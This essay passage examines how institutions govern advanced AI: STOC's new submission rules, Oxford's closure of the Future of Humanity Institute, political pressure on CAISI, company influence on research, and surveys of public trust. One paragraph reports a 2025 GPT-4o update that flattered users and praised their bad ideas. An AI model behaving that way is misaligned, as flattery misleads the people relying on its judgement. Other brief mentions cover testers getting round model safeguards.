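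STOC's 99-member programme committee debated the problem and voted for five changes, which the conference's steering committee approved. Nobody may author more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, which STOC had hidden from reviewers since 2023, and let the organisers publish their submissions. At least one author must explain the work in a 20- to 30-minute video. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how. The rules were public by September 23 and applied to papers due on November 2.

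Some of STOC's rules show signs of haste. The original call for papers told authors to post their work on a public website, but the organisers later took over that job. STOC had also promised that the written paper would remain "the primary object of review". In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Lance Fortnow hoped reviewers would stick to this, because judging the videos could hurt authors who aren't native speakers of English. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

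Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what reviewers should do with information about AI use. Authors are responsible for mistakes whether or not they used AI, and referees should look for errors in every paper. With more time for discussion, the committee might have found an answer or dropped the disclosure requirement.

STOC's public list of submissions had 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. The committee had forecast 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, so the effect of the limit is unclear. It described the changes as experiments and will use the results to improve later conferences, so a bad rule might do harm for only one year.

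ICLR has chosen differently, allowing established authors 20 papers each but newcomers only one. FOCS, the other leading theory conference, is moving more slowly. After a meeting in November 2026, *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio) invited researchers to comment until January 4, 2027, and told them the results wouldn't be binding.

STOC's rules show that academics can act within months when they run the organisation that makes the decision. But the rules govern how people write about algorithms and don't change what OpenAI or Google builds.

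### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) didn't have that freedom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, with three years of funding, to study the largest questions about humanity's future. It became one of the first academic centres to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and GovAI, which Leung helped lead, grew out of it.

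The Future of Humanity Institute closed on April 16, 2024. The institute attributes its closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. According to its closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The Oxford Times reported that Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's senior researchers, called its last years a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy".

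Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives examples of delay at a university. Staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant paid into their account. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a donor offered money to extend a forecasting project to the whole world. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. A forecast of the next wave has little value after that wave has passed, so the delay had the same effect as a refusal.

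Oxford's account is much shorter. A spokesperson told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that closing the institute had been a "difficult decision". The university also said it regularly considers how best to organise its research, and it recognised the institute's contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He had also asked about an offensive email on race that he wrote in 1996 and that became public in 2023, and the university told him the email had played no part in the decision.

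The institute had made itself hard to manage. Its staff travelled without risk assessments, used Gmail instead of the university's system and once left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". It had also grown larger than the faculty responsible for it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers.

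In the *FHI Final Report*, Sandberg writes that the Future of Humanity Institute was partly to blame because it put too little effort into university politics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. But he also argues that Oxford's preference for conventional academic careers sometimes stopped the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups.

Both accounts can be true. Rules on travel, hiring and outside contractors protect staff and the university's money, and a faculty can't exempt one institute just because its researchers think their subject is urgent. Still, the faculty's procedures suited permanent philosophy posts better than a fast-growing, multidisciplinary team. A university that wants to advise governments on AI would need a quicker way to accept money and hire engineers, and would need to set it up before the next emergency.

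### When speed is a fault

The June controls on Fable show what can go wrong when officials act first. They cut off even American users and came without technical evidence. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing the security concerns. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says that Anthropic still hadn't been told the reason for the controls, although officials had told reporters about a weakness in Fable's safeguards.

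If the weakness was as serious as officials believed, waiting for a full review could have helped attackers. An order with no end date and no timetable for producing evidence is harder to defend.

Hurried drafting can also slow later decisions. Trump called off the signing of his executive order on AI because he thought it too burdensome, then signed a very similar text on June 2. The order set no firm deadline for deciding whether it covered a particular model, so a developer could be left waiting for an answer.

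Companies make hasty decisions too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and praise their bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company later admitted that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because users who tried it liked it.

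OpenAI could correct that mistake quickly because the model ran on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. It makes sense to allow quick decisions when they can be reversed and to insist on more review otherwise.

### Deciding faster without losing review

Legislators can save time in an emergency by creating powers in advance and making each use of them expire. Congress could, for example, let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model for 14 days, provided the department gave its evidence to a judge within three days. Under such a law, the June controls would have lapsed on June 26, four days before Lutnick lifted them, unless the judge had extended them. Anthropic could also have challenged the evidence before the judge.

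Expiry dates on orders work only if someone other than the official who issued the order must approve its renewal. American presidents can renew national emergencies themselves, and they have kept one concerning Iran in force since 1979.

Technical details can change without a new law each time. The EU AI Act lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold for models that pose systemic risk, though the Parliament or national governments can block a change. Adjusting the threshold this way is much quicker than another three-year negotiation.

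AI could speed up some of the checking. For the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini to help them find mistakes before submitting. Regulators could use similar tools to search a company's safety documents for gaps, though they would be unwise to rely on that company's own model.

Slowing the technology is the other way to narrow the gap. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. An agency that already had the necessary powers could use that time to test the model and block its use. But legislators wouldn't have time to create those powers, since even the EU's hurried postponement took 250 days.

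## Independence from money and politics

An institution's independence depends on who can punish it for an unwelcome finding or decision, and on whether that threat changes what it does. Officials who can restrict a model within three days may still hold back if somebody powerful would dislike the result. Universities and companies face similar pressure.

| | Who can punish it | How |
|---|---|---|
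| Research university | Governments, companies, donors | Cancel grants and gifts, withdraw compute or access to models |
| Government testing centre | The president or ministers, the legislature | Replace its director, cut its budget, stop it publishing |
| AI company | Investors, large customers, staff, governments | Withhold capital, cancel contracts, resign, sue |

### Company money in universities

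Companies support academic AI research through grants, joint appointments and donated compute, and they can withdraw any of these. A grant may pay a professor's doctoral students for a few years, after which the company can decline to renew it. In a joint appointment, a professor works part-time for a company, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto from 2013 to 2023. Researchers who receive donated compute hope to receive more.

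Access to a company's product can matter as much as money. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. It said their software, which volunteers had installed to record the adverts they saw, broke its privacy rules, and it cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission publicly rejected that explanation. A company that sells access to a chatbot could also cut off researchers who embarrass it.

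Ties between companies and academics are common. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's. It examines the funding of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and reports that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding could be traced had received support from large technology companies. These four elite universities aren't typical, though, and many professors don't disclose who funds them.

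*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. A larger study, *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023), covered 78,187 publications on language processing and the CVs of 701 authors. It found that industry's presence grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022.

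None of these figures shows that company money changed a result, but there is better evidence that it is associated with a different choice of subjects. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones. They concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and compute, and less often covered AI's ethical and social effects. But the reason may be that companies fund people who already share their interests.

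*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński and colleagues, 2024) traced how phrases spread from paper to paper, as a rough measure of whose ideas caught on. The most successful phrases came in roughly equal shares from large technology companies, universities and collaborations between them.

Evidence of funding bias is much stronger in medicine, because researchers can compare many trials of similar treatments. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 34% more likely than others to have favourable conclusions. Someone could run a similar test in AI by asking researchers with and without company funding to judge the same model's safety. Until somebody does, it is reasonable to suspect bias but not to assume how large it is.

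Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether funding compromises universities' independence. Joan Donovan, who studied online misinformation at Harvard, alleged in 2023 that the university had closed her project to please donors connected with Facebook. Harvard denied this and said the project had ended because it lacked a faculty leader. Stanford's AI Index reported that AI companies were becoming less transparent, even though its supporters have included Google and OpenAI.

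Some economists think the worry about autonomy is overdone. Borsato and Llerena (2024), in *The US university-industry link in the R&D of AI*, argue that today's arrangements resemble American science before the Second World War, when large firms were prominent and public money was scattered. They find it hard to think of research whose funders, whether governments, businesses or princes, expected nothing in return. This is a good argument against the idea that universities were once free of such ties, but it doesn't show that the ties are harmless when researchers are examining the funder's own product.

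### Political pressure on universities

An American professor who turns down company money usually needs federal money instead. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million of grants and contracts with Columbia University, accusing it of failing to protect Jewish students. Columbia settled in July, agreeing to pay more than $220 million and accept an outside monitor, and the government restored most of the grants.

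The Trump administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's funding after the university refused a list of demands that included an outside audit of the range of viewpoints on its campus. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the freeze was illegal, and the government appealed. In a separate case, Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon, ordered the National Science Foundation to restore grants it had suspended at the University of California, Los Angeles.

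In October 2025 the Trump administration invited nine universities to sign a compact that tied favourable treatment in funding to conditions such as a tuition freeze and a limit on foreign students. MIT was the first to refuse, and most of the others followed. Universities can evidently resist political pressure, though resisting is easier with a large endowment such as Harvard's, which exceeds $50 billion.

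Although these disputes weren't about AI, the grants at stake paid for research in many fields, so a computer scientist could lose funding because of a campus protest.

Other decisions came closer to punishing researchers for their subject. In April 2025, NSF announced that it wouldn't support research on combating misinformation if others could use the work to restrict Americans' free speech. In August, an executive order put political appointees in charge of reviewing new grants and directed agencies to make grants easier to cancel. A professor who wants to study how chatbots spread false claims now has to consider how an appointee might read the proposal.

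The clearest case of retreat is an older one, at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false claims about elections. Republicans accused it of helping to censor conservatives, and it faced lawsuits and congressional subpoenas. In 2024 Stanford let the observatory's leading researchers go, but denied that it was dismantling the centre.

Congress has offered some protection. For 2026 the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half, and Congress refused most of the cut. But Congress doesn't fully control how the money is then used. According to *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money* (2026), from Representative Lofgren's office, the White House science office diverted NSF resources to its own priorities, including a programme called "Grand Research Challenges". The accusation comes from the opposition party, which was still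 asking for a briefing.

### What happened to CAISI

CAISI's scientists are even closer to the politicians who pay them. The centre has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The centre's emphasis changed along with its name. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre would be the industry's main point of contact in government. It would keep testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but it would also help to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a role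 that fits awkwardly with examining the industry's models.

The latest change of name seems to be cosmetic. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says better captures the technology's promise. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The list of duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost the same as in Lutnick's statement. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre.)

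The changes of leadership did more damage. In April 2026 the centre lost Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he became its director. The Commerce Department said it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court.

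His background could be a legitimate concern, since he would have supervised tests of his former employer's models. But officials could have addressed that concern by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic, and they didn't give it as their reason.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs all of NIST.

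### The order to stop publishing

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

The administration justifies this on security grounds. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a pause while agencies implement Trump's June executive order. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The order's test of hacking abilities is classified, so it made some sense to decide what should be secret before publishing more. A detailed account of how testers got round a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same.

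The centre still published some assessments. On July 17 it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. That month it also published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AISI of another Chinese model.

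These reports weaken the security argument because they show that the centre can warn people about a model's hacking abilities without publishing instructions. The administration could reply that potential victims need warnings about open-weight models, which anyone can download, while publishing the weaknesses of an American model might help China. That would justify leaving out details, but it is a weaker reason for not telling the public whether an American model did well or badly.

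Members of both parties objected. In a letter to the White House, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, supported the order's security aims but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify the halt. Khanna also cited reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan had called for such research.

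Three of the centre's senior officials were then set to move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was one of the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing.

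Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff at the US centre for AI safety to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, November 8, 2026). Critics feared that political appointees would alter or bury findings to suit the industry. Supporters thought that being nearer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. They have a point, since Transformer had found in July that decision-makers mostly ignored the centre.

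Officials have controlled who runs the tests and who hears about them, which may be enough to compromise the centre's independence, though nobody has shown that they changed a result. The centre's director has always worked under a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division. Britain's AISI is also part of a ministry, so its greater influence comes more from money and political support than from legal independence.

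### Lobbyists and witnesses

Companies can also influence the politicians who oversee government examiners. In 2025 the political group Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry is divided, but legislators on both sides must now consider what companies might spend at the next election.

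New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After technology companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would reduce the maximum fine to $1 million. Lobbying may not be the whole explanation, because Hochul also wanted the law to resemble California's.

Congress hears from companies more than it used to. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), 102 witnesses spoke about AI at congressional hearings in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry's share nearly tripled from 13% to 37% (about 38 witnesses), making it the largest group, while academia's fell to 15% (about 15 witnesses). The 13% can't refer to 2017, because one witness out of five would be 20%.

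Appearing at a hearing is an imperfect measure of influence, because committees sometimes summon executives to criticise them and professors can advise legislators in private. Still, an academic who appears alongside two or three company witnesses has less chance to correct their mistakes.

A single telephone call may be the most effective form of lobbying. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, led to the June export controls on Fable and Mythos. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Amazon's point of contact was the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, although he doesn't oversee AI testing.

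Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, and it also sells its own AI models. It had tested Fable, and its warning may have been sincere and useful. But CAISI, the government's own examiner, played only a marginal part in the decision. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI at all. Officials who can check a company's warning against a government test have less need to trust the company's motives.

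### Investors and the boards meant to resist them

AI companies face more direct financial pressure because they need a great deal of capital, and investors can attach conditions to it. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Companies can also punish their own researchers. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru objected, and her employment soon ended. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said she had been fired.

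Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so people harmed by a model can't use this law unless they own enough stock. In a listed company, that means 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

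Each company therefore has a further safeguard. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. The trustees can't own shares in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. The trust first used its main power in 2024, when it elected Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent to the board. Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings joined the next year. Board votes are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the trust's directors have ever blocked something that managers wanted. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so it protects the company's mission better from outside investors than from insiders.

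The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, can appoint and remove all the directors of the OpenAI company. Its safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. The Foundation held about 26% of the company's shares when the arrangement took effect in October 2025. The shares give it money for charitable work, but also a financial interest in OpenAI's commercial success. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so to overrule the company they would have to overrule decisions they had helped make.

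The non-profit's directors had already tried to use their power once, in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

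Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, worked at Georgetown University. Shortly before the dismissal, Altman had complained about a paper she co-wrote, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. The directors had full legal authority over the company, but they couldn't run it without its staff and investors.

State officials later had more success. OpenAI had planned to free its for-profit company from the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general could have gone to court, so unlike the directors, they didn't need the staff's loyalty.

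### Ways to protect unwelcome findings

Tenure, the oldest protection, means a university can dismiss a professor only for serious cause, such as misconduct, so a company or minister who dislikes a paper can't easily get its author sacked. But tenure doesn't pay for a laboratory, and it doesn't cover the doctoral students and research staff who do much of the work. Donovan didn't have tenure at Harvard, and the staff of CAISI and Anthropic don't have it either.

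Pooled funding prevents a company from punishing a particular researcher by withdrawing its money, because several funders pay into a common fund and independent experts decide who receives grants. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined with philanthropists to create such a fund, the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million. The companies could still stop contributing if they disliked the results as a whole. A compulsory levy would be safer. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $68 million a year from that company alone, more than four times CAISI's budget. However, a levy needs a law, and whoever controls the fund could apply political pressure. A board with fixed terms and some foreign academics would make this harder.

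In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI's role into law, and in July the White House's Kratsios told legislators that the centre could use more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The bill would make the centre hard to abolish but not independent, since the draft text (House Science Committee, 2026) leaves it inside NIST, with the commerce secretary in charge. Another appointee could still last only four days, as Burns did.

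The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has stronger protection, with a 15-year term and no risk of dismissal by the president. Congress could try to give CAISI's director similar protection within the executive branch, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. An examiner that reports to Congress would be better protected, though Congress could still cut its budget.

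A right to publish may be more valuable than a protected director, because violations are easier to see. A law could require CAISI to release a summary of each assessment within, say, 30 days, and send the dangerous details to officials and congressional committees in a classified annex. The same rule would help academics and the evaluators inside AI companies, whose hosts can currently redact reports or ask for delays. However, companies let CAISI test their models voluntarily, and some might stop if they knew the results would become public. A duty to publish therefore works best alongside a duty to submit models for testing.

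Whistleblower protection is the last resort when an institution hides what its employees know. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this practice after journalists exposed it. California's SB 53 now protects whistleblowers, but only a few people in a company may know enough to report anything, and their managers can often guess who did.

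For decades, the law has protected federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety. It may not protect them for disclosing an instruction to report to a different office or to hold back a paper. The two people who told the Associated Press about the White House's request had already left the government, but they still asked for anonymity because they feared repercussions for colleagues who remained.

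## Democratic mandate and public trust

Rules that protect an examiner from politicians also weaken voters' control over it. A CAISI director whom no president could dismiss would be freer to publish bad news about a model, but the public would have less say over how the director used that freedom. Whether this is acceptable depends on authorisation, competence and trust, which people often confuse.

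Surgery shows the difference between competence, authorisation and trust. The surgeon's skill is competence. The patient's consent is authorisation, and without it even a flawless operation is normally an assault. Trust is the patient's belief that the surgeon is skilled and means well, which can be mistaken if the surgeon is a fraud. A patient can also consent to surgery by someone they don't much trust.

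Millions of people can't each consent to a new AI model, so in a democracy they authorise decisions indirectly, by electing legislators who pass laws and supervise officials. An institution with this authorisation has legitimacy, whether or not it makes good decisions.

### Who should have a say

The argument for democratic authorisation starts from what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. For example, a company that releases a model capable of attacking hospital computers puts patients at risk even if they have never used the model.

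The principle covers too much if taken literally. Smartphones affected nearly everyone, but few people think Apple should have held a referendum before selling them. Defenders can narrow the principle to decisions that bind people by law or expose them to serious risks. A company could then choose its chatbot's tone by itself, but it could not decide alone how large a risk of catastrophe everyone else should bear.

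Governments also lack a mandate from all the people advanced AI affects. A model made in California affects people in Lagos, who cannot vote in American elections. Congress represents only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, but its mandate is still far broader than that of Anthropic's directors or Stanford's professors.

### The reply from expertise

Critics of this argument care more about the quality of decisions. Most voters can't tell a sound safety test from a poor one, and a mistake with popular support could be disastrous. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to have an incompetent group make high-stakes decisions for them, even if that group is the electorate.

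A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 partly supports letting the public decide. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each person has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. It would be rash to assume that voters judge independently, or that each is more likely to be right than wrong, when the question is whether an AI model has hidden goals and most of them have read the same few news stories.

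In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues against rule by experts without assuming that voters are wise. He thinks it is a fallacy to infer that people who know best should rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People can also reasonably disagree about who the experts are and which of them to believe. For example, the AI researchers who signed the July letter on pacing couldn't agree on whether development should ever stop.

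The two sides are easier to reconcile if experts and voters answer different questions. Experts can estimate the chance that a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Whether that chance is worth accepting in return for better medicines is a question of values, and a virologist's answer should count no more than a nurse's. Britain divides monetary policy in roughly this way. The elected government sets the inflation target, and an appointed committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. The division is never complete, because experts can sway the final decision through what they choose to measure and how they describe their uncertainty.

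On this view, unelected scientists can hold power if an elected body gives it to them and can take it back. AISI's staff answer to a minister, who answers to Parliament. The academics who score companies' transparency have no such mandate. They don't need one to publish scores, but they would if a low score could keep a model off the market.

A company's directors have a mandate from its shareholders, which covers the shareholders' property. Customers give limited consent when they accept the terms of service, but neither group can consent for bystanders. A company can reply that it obeys laws made by elected legislators, but this is a good defence only where the legislators have considered the danger. Leung suggested in 2018 that people might accept less democracy in return for speed and better rules, but somebody would have to ask them.

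### Trusted to do what?

Surveys about AI mostly ask whether people trust an institution to do a particular job, and the job varies. Someone might trust MIT to build a model but not want it to write the rules for OpenAI. The same person might be happy for a government to regulate chatbots but not to use them to decide who gets welfare benefits.

Trust to develop AI is easily confused with trust to manage it, as coverage of an early survey shows. For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked 2,000 American adults in June 2018 how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI in the best interests of the public. University researchers came first with 50%, just ahead of the US military with 49%. A separate question about managing the development and use of AI didn't list university researchers as an option. Campus Technology's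 *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* nevertheless reported that university researchers had also come first for managing AI.

The lead over the military also means little, because each person rated only five of the 15 bodies. About 670 people rated each one, so the margin of error is roughly four percentage points.

Three later surveys also compared universities with governments and companies. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center of the Swiss university EPFL, surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, surveyed 1,048 American adults on May 6, 2026.

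| Job in the question | Survey | Universities | Government | Technology or AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI in the public's interest | Zhang and Dafoe, US | 50% | 30% (civilian) | 44% |
| Manage its development and use | Zhang and Dafoe, US | Not asked | 26% (federal) | 41% |
| Develop and use AI in the public's interest | University of Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries | 78–88% (range includes health bodies) | 58–65% | 64–84% |
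| Develop and use AI responsibly | EPFL AI Center, Switzerland | 57% | 42% | 10% |
| Use AI responsibly | Laughlin, US | −3 (with schools) | −28 (federal) | −14 |

Universities rank highest in every survey that includes them, but the percentages aren't comparable across surveys. The 47-country survey gives separate percentages for advanced and emerging economies, and both include people with only "moderate" confidence. Without those people, the figure for large technology companies in advanced economies falls from 64% to 30%.

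Laughlin's figures are net scores, the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who distrust it. A score of −3 could mean 40% trust and 43% distrust, with few people undecided, or 10% and 13%, with most undecided. The score also covers schools, so it may reflect trust in a local primary school as much as trust in Stanford.

The Swiss survey is the most useful here because the same people answered questions about both trust and governance. Respondents trusted universities the most to develop and use AI. But 31% said the Swiss government should have the main responsibility for governing it, while 17% chose independent bodies such as expert committees, 6% chose technology companies, and 27% didn't know. Many people apparently trust universities with AI but still want their government to be in charge of it.

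### Regulating without being trusted

Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the 30 countries that the polling company Ipsos surveyed in March and April 2025. The average was 54%, according to the public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. The chapter also cites a Pew Research Center survey from that spring, in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively" and 47% didn't. The 13-point difference may come partly from the wording, since people can expect a regulator to be effective without expecting it to be responsible, and partly from the samples.

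People make a similar distinction when governments use AI themselves, with more confidence in better-tailored services than in fairness or privacy. In a 2025 survey across its member countries, the OECD (2026) found that 43% were confident AI would help government agencies tailor services to individual needs. Only 35% expected fair and unbiased treatment, and 32% expected agencies to protect their personal data. The Dutch government gave people reason to worry when it wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds.

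For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who trusted their government were no more likely than others to agree that AI needs regulation. Distrust of a government may even be a reason to want written rules, since rules also limit what officials can do.

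Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which each person chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. This let the researchers measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

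A safety aim made the most difference, scoring 12 percentage points above an innovation aim. The preference for government over firms was only about a quarter as large, and it disappeared for AI at work. This supports governments as rule-makers, but not very strongly. Universities weren't an option, so the results don't show how they would compare.

### The popularity of "none of the above"

In March and April 2025, a survey by Sargent and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, asked 2,000 American adults how important it was that AI matching or exceeding human abilities "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% answered 10. Support this broad is hard to dismiss, although few people would object to a "responsible entity".

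The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who named an institution, partnerships between countries or with business were the most common choice.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people who chose it could also have distrusted everyone on the list or preferred something missing from it, such as a university. The paper also presents the answers as showing who should oversee advanced AI, but operating a system and overseeing it are different jobs. A person could reasonably want Google to run Gemini and a government to inspect it.

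People who cared more about monitoring did lean towards partnerships between countries. The paper's regression implies that each extra point on the importance scale went with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. Opinion was more narrowly divided in a poll by Fathom, which promotes private auditing of AI, where 49% chose international coordination and 41% chose full American control.

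### Countries and parties

Attitudes to government and companies vary greatly between countries. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Brazilians in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private rule-makers where states are less able to govern complex technology.

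Chinese respondents preferred rules written by government, as Americans, Britons and Germans did. But Chinese citizens can't vote out their national government, and people in an authoritarian state may not answer questions about it freely. A government can therefore score highly on trust without a democratic mandate.

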